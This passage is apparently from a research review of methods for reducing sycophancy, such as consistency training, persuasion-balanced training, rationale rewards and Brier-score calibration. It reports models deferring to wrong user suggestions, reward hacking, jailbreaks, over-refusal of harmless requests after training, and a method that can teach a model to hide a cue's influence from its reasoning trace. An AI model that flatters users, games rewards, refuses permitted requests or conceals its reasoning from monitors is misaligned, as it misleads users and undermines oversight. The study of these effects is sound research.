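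Some of these models may never have made the check while solving the puzzle. The separate check let them write out their working, but when they had to give a one-word verdict on a whole solution, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. The separate check also included only invalid solutions, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored perfectly. Most models could still judge individual conditions, so they were probably not completely unable to check.

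Tasks from physics and molecular biology support this explanation. Where the models' checks were informative, the models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. Ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working before answering, though they were allowed 4,096. Gemma 4 31B often wrote more. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer briefly. When it could write more, it adopted 45% in the third of cases with the least working and 21% in the third with the most. Part of the gap between how models judge an answer and whether they use it may therefore come from failing to check.

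Kawada and Kellis looked inside the models for a warning signal that a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem had the wrong last digit. Probes could tell these answers from wrong answers with the correct last digit, scoring 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.75 in Gemma 4 E4B, where guessing would score about 0.5. Steering along the corresponding direction raised Gemma's adoption of the proposed answers from 37% to 53% but barely changed Llama's. The largest change in the odds at any layer tested was 17.8 decibans for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama.

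The signal was at least as easy to read in Llama, where it had almost no effect. So detecting a warning signal with a probe does not show that the warning will influence the answer. However, this signal was only about the last digit, and another direction might have changed Llama's answers.

A model's judgment of a proposed answer can also depend on the answer it has already given. When asked before answering 60 arithmetic problems, Llama labeled the proposed number correct in 58 cases, but it then gave that number as its answer in only 28. Kawada and Kellis then replaced activations in Llama so that it never gave the proposed number. It still labeled 58 correct when asked before answering, but it labeled all 60 incorrect when asked afterward.

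## Training a model to answer the same with and without the cue

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with or without a cue in the prompt, whereas steering and pruning alter a finished model directly. For the Titan question, a developer would give the model the question without the user's guess and record its answer. The developer would then add "I think it's B" to the prompt and train the model to give the recorded answer.

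The target is whatever the model answered without the guess, so the developer does not need to know which gas is correct. An earlier method, from Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2023, did require the correct answers. They fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which a user's opinion had no connection to whether a claim was true. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method does not teach consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

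### Matching the text of the answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version that matches the model's output, known as BCT. They collected GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to about 10,000 prompts, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. They then added a user's suggestion to each prompt and fine-tuned the model to write its original response, which minimizes

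loss = −log P(original response | prompt with cue)

The user's suggestion was a random option, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested. Half of the training data was ordinary requests, to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The control model had the same amount of further training on its own answers, but without cues.

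| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Mislabelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Distractor fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Planted earlier answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Distractor argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Among the cues shown, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced the effect of distractor arguments least, perhaps because the model copies faulty steps from an argument instead of just favouring an option. Accuracy without cues fell only from 62.9% to 61.5%. But on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, an early sign that BCT can make a model ignore input it should use.

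### Matching what happens inside the model

Irpan and colleagues proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's activations while it reads the prompt. The loss is

average of ‖activation with cue − original model's activation without cue‖²

The average covers every layer and every position in the text that ends both prompts, which excludes the cue. An experiment with Gemma 2 2B suggested that this could work. Without intervention, the model avoided a user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. When the researchers replaced its activations throughout the prompt with those from the uncued version, the rate rose to 86%. Replacing them at a single layer raised it only to 65%.

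ACT and BCT worked about equally well against sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, had less room to improve. Its rate rose from 86.0% to 86.7% after ACT and 89.2% after BCT. Direct preference optimization, which trained the model to prefer the uncued response to the cued one, lowered Gemini's rate to 73.0%.

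Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained for consistency may learn to ignore too much. They also tried both methods on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce this side effect.

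Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches where the model's attention heads look. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compare each head's attention with and without the cue at every position the two prompts share. A head's attention at one position is a set of weights that add up to 1. If *P* is the set without the cue, *Q* the set with it and *M* their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

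JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

The measured difference between the two patterns is zero when they are identical and largest when they do not overlap. Across five models, AttCT reduced the cue's effect on new questions to about 2% of its original size on average. These questions used cue wordings from the training data, so the result does not show that the training works against other kinds of cue. On a separate sycophancy benchmark written by Anthropic's models, none of the methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of sycophantic answers from 94% to below 88%.

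### Matching how often the model gives the cued answer

BCT can teach a model to hide a cue's influence. Its target responses come from prompts without the cue, so they never mention the cue. A model might learn to follow a cue such as the user's guess without mentioning it in its reasoning trace, which would make the trace less useful for monitoring. Imran and colleagues designed rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) to avoid this. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the cued answer as often with the cue as without it, and does not constrain the rest of the response.

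For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. If *p* is the share of cued responses that choose the cued option and *p*₀ is the share of uncued responses that do, each cued response earns

reward = −(*p* − *p*₀)(*y* − *p*)

where *y* is 1 if the response chooses the cued option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model answers B to the Titan question 10% of the time on its own and 60% of the time after the user suggests B. A response of B then earns −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20, and any other response earns +0.30. Once the two rates are equal, every response earns zero.

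Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to resist distractor arguments. BCT reduced the influence of these arguments more than RMCT did. On cues not used in training, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With gpt-oss, only RMCT lowered the average effect of those cues, because BCT made the model much more likely to follow a planted earlier answer.

When a cue still changed the answer, the models mentioned it much less often after BCT. RMCT mostly preserved these mentions, although gpt-oss mentioned the trained cue less often than before. RMCT therefore reduces the pressure to hide a cue but does not guarantee that the model will disclose it. RMCT needed 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. However, RMCT required more than 16,000 sampled responses to those 64 questions.

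### The four methods on the same data

The papers that introduced these methods tested only cues that named a wrong answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared all four methods on the same data and also tested cues that named the correct answer. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion. The models replied with a letter and no reasoning.

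One test covered the trained cue and five other types, all naming wrong options. It counted how often a cue made the model give up a correct answer. Another test used 400 new questions with six wordings of the user's suggestion in four positions, and each suggestion named either a wrong option or the correct one. For this test, the researchers calculated two drops:

- The harmful drop is the fall in how often a wrong suggestion spoils an answer that was right without it.
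- The helpful drop is the fall in how often a correct suggestion fixes an answer that was wrong without it.

| Model and method | Followed trained cue | Followed other cues | Harmful drop, in points | Helpful drop, in points | Helpful ÷ harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before | 49% | 55% | | | |
| Gemma, BCT | 12% | 42% | 30 | 38 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 24% | 48% | 25 | 31 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 26% | 49% | 21 | 28 | 1.32 |
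| Gemma, RMCT | 9% | 28% | 38 | 42 | 1.10 |
| Llama, before | 56% | 42% | | | |
| Llama, BCT | 35% | 42% | 4 | 15 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 24% | 33% | 19 | 25 | 1.33 |
| Llama, AttCT | 27% | 35% | 17 | 23 | 1.36 |
| Llama, RMCT | 4% | 19% | 38 | 47 | 1.24 |

All four methods made the trained cue less effective, but they worked less well against other types of cue. BCT made distractor arguments more effective, raising the rate at which Llama followed them from 51% to 74%. Gupta and colleagues would call a method selective if its helpful drop were at most half its harmful drop, but every helpful drop was larger than the harmful one. Llama's ratio of helpful to harmful drop for BCT is extreme mainly because the harmful drop was so small.

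Ratios above 1 arise partly because the original models followed correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. As proportions of the starting rates, the two drops were similar, with ratios of 0.84 to 1.06 except for Llama trained with BCT. The two drops also come from different questions. To remove that difference, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. When the suggestion came before the options, ACT cut Llama's rate of following correct suggestions from 66% to 18%, and its rate of following wrong ones from 57% to 15%.

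The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the models were small and answered without reasoning, and each method kept its own training settings. Training can also make larger models follow correct cues less often. In an experiment that Gupta and colleagues cite, Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna trained two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters towards a target equivalent to BCT's, and the models became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

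### Why the objective rewards ignoring the cue

All four methods penalize a model for behaving differently with and without the cue. None of their objectives includes the correct answer, so a model that ignores the cue reaches the minimum whether the cue is right or wrong.

The Titan example shows that BCT penalizes even a warranted update. Without the user's guess, the model gives C a probability of 70% and each other option 10%. If the developer samples many target answers from these probabilities, the average loss is

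−Σ (uncued probability) × ln(cued probability)

The loss is smallest, at 0.94, when the cued and uncued probabilities are equal. After a guess from the user who is right 60% of the time, the model should move to 52% for C and 33% for B. This shift raises the loss to 1.09, so training pushes the model back towards ignoring the guess.

The same thing happened in the training data. The suggestion was correct on 239 of the 1,213 questions, but on 144 of those 239, BCT trained Gemma to reject it in favour of its own answer.

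RMCT's objective has another undesirable solution. A model that always answered D would choose the cued option equally often with and without the cue. In early runs at higher learning rates, Gemma collapsed to a constant answer. The version in the table was less extreme but still answered D to 54% of uncued questions, which accounts for part of its apparent resistance to cues.

### Whether losing a user's guess is a loss

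Consistency training is usually defended on the grounds that a cue without valid evidence, such as a random guess, should have no influence. By this standard, the training in Gupta and colleagues' experiment taught roughly the right response. The suggestions were correct 20% of the time, slightly worse than chance on a question with four options. Such a suggestion is worth about −1.3 decibans by the formula for a source of known reliability, so ignoring it is nearly optimal.

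The test of selectivity is also demanding. Bayes' rule gives a correct suggestion and a wrong one from the same user the same weight, and the model's own knowledge determines which one changes the answer. Training that reduces the influence of both equally is therefore not a mistake if the remaining weight suits the user's reliability.

The defence fails when the user is usually right. If the user with the 95% record suggests B, a model that has fully learned to ignore suggestions would leave the probability of B at 10% instead of raising it to 86%. The case for ignoring a bare guess is therefore strongest when there is no evidence that the user does better than chance.

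The closest test of a reliable user is Bayes-BCT, a variant in which Gupta and colleagues shifted the target answers towards the suggestion as if the user were right 80% of the time. In the Titan example, this would make the target B in 57% of cases and C in 33%. Training on these targets left both right and wrong suggestions with more influence. On Gemma, the harmful drop shrank from 30 points to 19 and the helpful drop from 38 to 28. On Llama, wrong suggestions became slightly more effective than before training.

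Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure because the variant was not selective. But its targets taught the model to trust every suggestion equally, so one would expect a uniform increase in influence. On Gemma, an assumed accuracy of 50% gave a result between ordinary BCT and the 80% version. Developers can apparently use this method to adjust how much a model trusts users in general. But the experiment did not vary the user's actual reliability, so it could not teach the model which users to trust.

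Another variant of BCT used the answer key to choose better targets, but this alone did not make the training selective on Gemma or Llama. The variant kept the model's correct answers as targets, replaced wrong answers with the correct one when the suggestion was right, and dropped the remaining questions. On Gemma, the influence of correct suggestions still fell about as much as the influence of wrong ones, by 24 and 23 points. On Llama, the training barely reduced the influence of wrong suggestions.

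### Models that already defer to users

Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models they had deliberately made sycophantic. They had fine-tuned these models to confirm users' answers to greatest common divisor problems. The users' answers were always correct in the fine-tuning data, but the models then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

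ACT increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and reduced it in only 10% of runs. BCT increased it by an average of 10.0 points, but the direction of the effect varied enough between runs that this could be chance. But in models trained to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, both methods cut that behavior by about 50 points.

Africa and Mani explain that earlier studies started with models that usually behaved well on uncued prompts, while their own sycophantic models often behaved badly on those prompts too, so training reinforced the bad behaviour. This explanation seems incomplete, because the uncued prompt in their example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no proposed answer to confirm.

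Their models had also learned from examples in which trusting the user was always right. Deferring was reasonable given that data, but it was an error in tests where the user was always wrong. Ordinary assistants may be less vulnerable. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions made from base models but had almost no effect on average in versions made from finished assistants.

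### Cues in other positions

In the Titan prompt, the user's suggestion comes after the options. Gupta and colleagues had trained their models with the suggestion before the question, and for most methods the benefit shrank when the suggestion came later. The table shows how much of the influence of wrong suggestions each method removed. A negative number means the influence grew.

| Model and method | Before question (trained) | Just before options | Just after options | End of prompt |
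|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Llama's RMCT was the clear exception. Gemma's RMCT seems to be one too, but a stricter count that allows for its preference for D puts its reductions after the options at only 18% and 10%. Late suggestions were stronger to begin with, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. Among suggestions that the original Llama had followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of their influence when they came before the options and 17% when they came after.

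A likely reason is that these models process text from left to right. When the suggestion comes first, it can affect how the model processes every word of the question, and training can correct the effect there. A suggestion after the options cannot affect how the model processes the earlier words, so it can influence the answer only through the few positions that remain.

Varying the position of the suggestions during training helped. When Gupta and colleagues trained with suggestions at all four positions, BCT removed 93% of the influence of suggestions at the end of the prompt for Gemma and 55% for Llama. But for Llama, the reduction for suggestions before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Training on all four positions also removed more of the benefit of correct suggestions. A model can therefore learn to ignore suggestions in more places without getting better at judging them.

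### What remains inside the model

Gupta and colleagues had found a circuit of attention heads through which cues affect the answer, and consistency training left that circuit in place. Patching the circuit's heads corrected 82% of Gemma's cue-induced errors before training and 84% to 91% of the remaining ones after. For Llama, it corrected 65% before training and 60% to 81% after, depending on the method. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

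The training seems to weaken the cue's signal before it reaches these heads. The researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the originals, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%.

Earlier work had concluded that BCT teaches a different solution from ACT. ACT is designed to reduce a distance between activations, and Irpan and colleagues found that BCT increased it. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT and AttCT shifted Gemma 3 4B's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different direction. These results are compatible with a shared circuit, because different changes to a model can weaken the signal that reaches the same heads.

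Because the circuit remains, later training could restore its influence. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples. Gemma trained with RMCT then followed the trained cue 20% of the time, up from 9%, and Llama trained with ACT followed it 43% of the time, up from 24%. The original models also followed the cue more often after the same fine-tuning, rising from 49% to 59% in Gemma and from 56% to 70% in Llama, so much of the increase was a general effect of the extra training. A developer who fine-tunes a model after consistency training should therefore test its response to cues again.

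## Training a model to tell good evidence from bad

Consistency training reduced the influence of good suggestions about as much as that of bad ones, because nothing in its objective distinguishes them. To teach a model the difference, a developer needs a training signal that depends on whether a suggestion is good, and researchers have tried several.

| What the training rewards | Labels it needs | What decides which evidence is good |
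|---|---|---|
| Keeping or changing an answer at the right time | The correct answer to each question | Whether the message points to the correct answer |
| Finding the useful passage | The correct answer and a passage that helps | Whoever writes or picks the passage |
| Stating accurate probabilities | What turned out to be true | Outcomes, over many cases |
| Imitating Bayes' rule | How reliable each source is | The developer's assumptions about the source |

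### Examples of when to hold and when to yield

Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train four open models on pairs of replies. In one kind of example, the model had answered correctly and the user replied, "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X was wrong. The preferred reply kept the first answer. In the other kind, the model had answered wrongly and then received a reference note supporting the correct answer, and the preferred reply switched to that answer. The researchers trained each model on the first kind alone, the second kind alone, and both.

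Before training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 71% of its correct answers when the user pushed back. It corrected 61% of its wrong answers when given the note. The table shows how training changed these two rates on each dataset, in percentage points. Good training would lower the first rate and raise the second.

| Llama 3.1 8B: change in yielding / change in correction | Pressure examples | Evidence examples | Both |
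|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| Little-known people and places | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

The worst result was on fact checking, where training on pressure examples cut yielding from roughly 91% to 58% but also cut correction from about 80% to 26%. When the user presented the same note as their own claim, correction fell by 48.9 points, from about 56% to 7%. But the same training improved both behaviours on questions about little-known people and places, so it does not always reduce correction.

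Across all four models, training on pressure examples alone reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence. Training on both kinds of example improved every measure in 9 of the 16 combinations and gave mixed results in the other 7. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies also gave mixed results, so the problem is not specific to preference training.

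These counts make the trade-off look somewhat more common than it is, because Ma and colleagues include any decline, however small. For example, they count Llama's result on common misconceptions because correction fell by three points when the user presented the note. The test had only 120 questions, and the model had answered about half of them wrongly, so three points is about two questions. The losses in fact checking and algebra are far too large to dismiss in this way.

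Qwen3 8B was the hardest model to improve. It yielded to pressure only 17% of the time before training, and training it on pressure examples raised that rate on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies lowered the rate on three of the four, so the choice of training method matters for a model that already resists pressure.

A more basic limitation is that the user's pushback was always wrong and the reference note was always right. A model could therefore do well by learning to trust notes and distrust users, without judging the content of either message. Llama's algebra results suggest that it learned something like this from the pressure examples. Its correction rate fell by 18.3 points when a worked solution came as a reference note, but by 53.2 points when the same solution began with "I think", the words that also opened the pushback. Ma and colleagues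 did not test false or conflicting notes. Such a test would show whether the models trained on both kinds of example were weighing the evidence or recognizing its format.

### Persuasion in both directions

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made this shortcut harder to use by giving good and bad persuasion the same form. In their method, persuasion-balanced training (PBT), two small models discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn, the researchers prompt the speaker with several different instructions, such as to argue logically, appeal to emotion or establish its credibility. Each reply starts a separate branch of the conversation.

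A reply earns one point if its answer is correct, plus one point for each correct later reply that descends from it. For example, one question is when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley. Suppose a model correctly answers 1931 and its partner insists on 1998. Standing firm scores 3 if it leads to two more correct replies, while giving in scores 1 if it leads to one correct reply. The researchers train the model to prefer the higher-scoring reply. When the partner is right, the same scoring favours giving in. Examples of resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds.

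They tested the models on new conversations. In half of these, the model had a correct answer and the partner argued for a wrong one, and in the other half the roles were reversed.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct when it should resist | Correct when it should accept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
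| PBT | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the 70B model only to resist left it almost unable to accept corrections and did not improve its resistance, partly because some of the trained versions refused to answer questions. PBT improved both resistance and acceptance of corrections. It also raised overall accuracy for two smaller models, though Mistral 7B accepted corrections slightly less often. In a separate test, the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the user asked "Are you sure?", while the PBT version's stayed at about 73%.

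Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined how the 8B version of the model decided whether to switch. They could predict its decision with 96% accuracy from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and its partner's alone. How confident the partner sounded made no significant difference. The training had apparently taught the model to compare the two answers and pick the more plausible one.

This works well for trivia, where a model can often recognize a correct answer that it failed to produce, but it is not the same as weighing evidence. In the Titan example, the model initially gives C a probability of 70% and B 10%. If it only compared these probabilities, it would keep C even when the user with the 95% record suggests B. The analysis did not measure how good the partner's argument was, so it cannot show whether a strong argument for an implausible answer would have succeeded.

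PBT may have avoided some of the trade-offs that Ma and colleagues found because its test conversations came from the same process as its training data. The tests also differed in what they required, since a model can choose between two familiar answers from memory but has to rely on the note when it doesn't know the answer.

### Testing whether models accept valid corrections

Later tests count good changes of answer as well as bad ones. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, found that assistants differed widely in how well they resisted pressure and how selectively they updated. Models that were willing to update were not necessarily selective, since a model that accepts every correction also accepts the wrong ones.

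The result of such a test can depend on how much the model is allowed to write. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counted how often a challenge led models to correct a wrong answer and how often it led them to abandon a correct one. When the models had room to reason, a challenge with no information in it could prompt them to find their own mistakes. Training a model to hold firm whenever a user says "Are you sure?" may therefore remove some useful self-correction, and a test that allows only a short reply could miss the loss.

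The quality of the corrections matters too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used a language model to write rebuttals that tried to change another model's answer. Each rebuttal included an explanation, a citation and an abstract, and the language model was told to fabricate support even when it was arguing for the correct answer. A fabricated paper is as easy to write for a false answer as for a true one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that spotted the fake and kept its wrong answer would have treated the citation correctly, but the test would count this as a missed correction. Ma and colleagues' notes, which they drew mostly from Wikipedia and from explanations supplied with the datasets, are a better test of whether a model uses real evidence.

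### Rewarding the useful passage

A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the right evidence, because it might have remembered the answer or guessed. Lee and colleagues therefore designed the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), which also rewards a model for identifying the helpful passage. They built a training set called NoisyInstruct, in which each question comes alone, with a hint, with a distractor or with both. A hint gives background that helps solve the problem without stating the answer. Language models wrote most of the hints and the distractors that resemble the question.

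Training on a question with both a hint and a distractor works as follows:

1. The model writes three responses. In each, it reasons about the question, copies or paraphrases the information it finds useful into a marked section, and gives an answer.
2. A second language model, acting as judge, checks whether the answer is correct.
3. The judge compares the marked section with the real hint and awards a point if they match.
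4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

In the Titan prompt, the handbook page would be the hint and the story about the user's father would be the distractor. Suppose one response copies the figures for the density of the air and answers nitrogen, a second copies part of the story but also answers nitrogen, and a third copies the story and answers methane. A reward for correct answers alone would score the first two equally. If copying the right passage and answering correctly each earn one point, RARE gives the three responses 2, 1 and 0 points, so training favours the first.

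Lee and colleagues compared this method with others on NoisyBench, their collection of 11 tests. The table shows the average scores with hard negatives, which are distractors that resemble the question.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 | 6.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
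| Reward for correct answers, plus RARE | 33.4 | 44.4 | 25.6 |

Fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, even though its examples showed the models which information to use. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities a model already had. Reinforcement learning avoided the problem, perhaps because the model learns from responses it wrote itself. Most of Qwen3-4B's improvement came from rewarding correct answers, and RARE added about two points for each model.

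With random documents, the reported gain from RARE is much larger, but it is miscalculated. The paper gives Qwen3-4B an average of 55.5, compared with 38.1 for correct answers alone. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6, so RARE added about 6 points instead of 17.

Two other findings support the idea that RARE improves how models use their context. The share of reasoning traces that followed a distractor fell during training. The models also did better on questions with no distractors, so they had not just learned to discard text.

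But RARE teaches a model to recognize relevance, which is only part of weighing evidence. The hints are meant to be helpful and the distractors useless, so the model never has to decide how far to trust a relevant source that may be wrong. The method also depends on the models that write the hints and judge the responses. If the judge misses a valid clue because it differs from the official hint, training will discourage the model from using that clue.

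### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Rewarding accurate probabilities avoids having to label each piece of evidence. The developer asks the model how likely a claim is, finds out whether it was true, and penalizes the model according to its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is

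*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The model cannot affect the first term on the right, which reflects how unpredictable the claim is. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

Some penalties that look reasonable lack this property. The table compares the Brier score with the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome, for a claim with a 70% chance of being true.

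| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The plain difference rewards a model for claiming to be certain. A reward that checks only whether the model favoured the right side is the same whether the model gave that side 51% or 100%, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence.

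The Brier score also encourages a model to use evidence properly, even if no one labels which evidence is good. If a model treats an irrelevant result as important, its probabilities will move away from the truth and its average penalty will rise. Its penalty will also be higher than it could be if it ignores a strong result.

### The Ibis0 models

Igoe and colleagues used this approach to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on EDB-Bio, their benchmark of biological hypotheses with the deciding experiment hidden. They call the resulting models Ibis0. One version states a probability immediately and another reasons first, and both receive a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty. The third, a classifier, outputs a single number instead of text and is trained with a logarithmic penalty, which is also strictly proper.

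All three did better than always answering 50%, a baseline that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 had significantly beaten. The classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, and ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Opus 5. Reasoning gave no further benefit after training.

The version that answered immediately was the best at changing its beliefs by the right amount. Its β, the slope that equals 1 when updates are the right size, rose from 0.13 before training to 0.89, so its updates were only slightly too large on average. The classifier had a better Brier score, but its β was only 0.41. A model can therefore make good forecasts overall and still overreact to individual results, so developers need to measure forecast accuracy and update size separately.

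This version also came closest to the experts' ranking of which evidence was relevant, although its training did not include that ranking. The match was still loose, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 in the three areas of biology. An alternative that takes less computation is to adjust a finished model's probabilities with a simple formula fitted to past outcomes. This came close to Ibis0's calibration but could not improve the ranking of hypotheses, because the formula keeps them in the same order.

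### Choosing experiments and moving to new domains

Better probabilities can help a researcher decide what to test next. Igoe and colleagues gave models 16 possible experiments with hidden results and let them choose which to reveal. The team measured, in bits, how much the first result reduced uncertainty. A 50% probability has one bit of uncertainty, and moving from 50% to 73% removes about 0.155 bits.

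The researchers used Ibis0 to search for the most informative experiment. For each candidate experiment, another trained model generated one result that supported the hypothesis being tested and one that did not. Ibis0 then estimated how much each result would change the probability it assigned to the main hypothesis. On average, this search gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that simply picked an experiment when asked, which gained 0.062 bits. Random choice gained 0.023 bits.

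Much of Ibis0's advantage came from the search, since Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to pick an experiment directly. The comparison may also favour the search, because Igoe and colleagues used an Ibis0 model to measure the information gained by every method. Reducing uncertainty isn't always progress, because a model can become more confident in something false. The probability given to the true conclusion accounts for this, and on that measure the search only slightly outperformed Opus 5.

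To test whether the training carried over to new subjects, the researchers trained the classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. It stayed well calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were more likely. It kept 70% of the fully trained classifier's performance on drug effects and only 26% on genetic associations.

The model may have stayed calibrated in new areas only because half of the hypotheses were true in every area. A model that had learned to keep its probabilities centred on 50% would look well calibrated in any of them. A test with a different share of true hypotheses would show whether the model had learned more than that. The loss of ranking ability is easier to explain, because judging whether evidence about one drug applies to another requires knowledge of the subject.

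Training on outcomes requires many claims that have since been settled. Biology databases contain tens of thousands of them, but many questions people ask an assistant never get a clear answer. Outcomes also reflect the biases of whoever records them. A model trained to predict court sentences could score well by learning that courts are harsher to people registered in rural areas.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

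When a developer knows how reliable a source is, the developer can calculate the right probability with Bayes' rule. The developer could write many versions of the Titan prompt that state how often the user has been right, and train the model to match the calculated answer. The target for B would be 4% if the user is right 10% of the time, 33% if the user is right 60% of the time and 86% if the user is right 95% of the time. Because the targets rise with the user's record, a model could not match them by ignoring every user or trusting every user.

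A calculated target contains more information than an outcome, which shows only whether B was right in one case. If B has a 33% chance of being right, the target gives that figure in a single example, while estimating it from outcomes to within seven points would take about 170 cases.

Gupta and colleagues' Bayesian variant of consistency training used targets of this kind but assumed that every user was equally accurate. Varying the user's track record from prompt to prompt would be a fairer test of whether a model can learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

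A model trained by imitation also copies the developer's mistakes. For example, a developer who assumes that a user's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers would set the target for methane too high if methane is a common mistake. Ordinary prompts also rarely state a source's record, so a model trained only on prompts that do would still have to learn to estimate reliability from other clues.

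### Emotional and socially loaded material

These methods have had little testing on material likely to sway people for bad reasons. In Ma and colleagues' work, users only insisted that an answer was wrong. The Ibis0 models read structured summaries of experiments. PBT's training conversations could include emotional appeals, but they were about trivia, and its separate test of resistance to misinformation used only logical arguments. These tests don't show how a trained model would respond to a grieving user or a sympathetic defendant.

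RARE comes closer, because NoisyBench includes BBQ, the test of social bias. In one BBQ question, a lawyer and a bartender discuss their careers, and the model must say who did very well in high school. The text doesn't give enough information, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell. With random documents in front of the question, one model chose the lawyer, reasoning from a stereotype about bartenders. On BBQ with hard negatives, Qwen3-4B scored 68.7 before training, 72.3 after training with rewards for correct answers, and 76.7 with RARE added. With random documents, its score fell slightly under both methods, from 91.0 to 89.2. The gain is encouraging but limited to one kind of bias, and the distractors were irrelevant texts, not appeals to sympathy.

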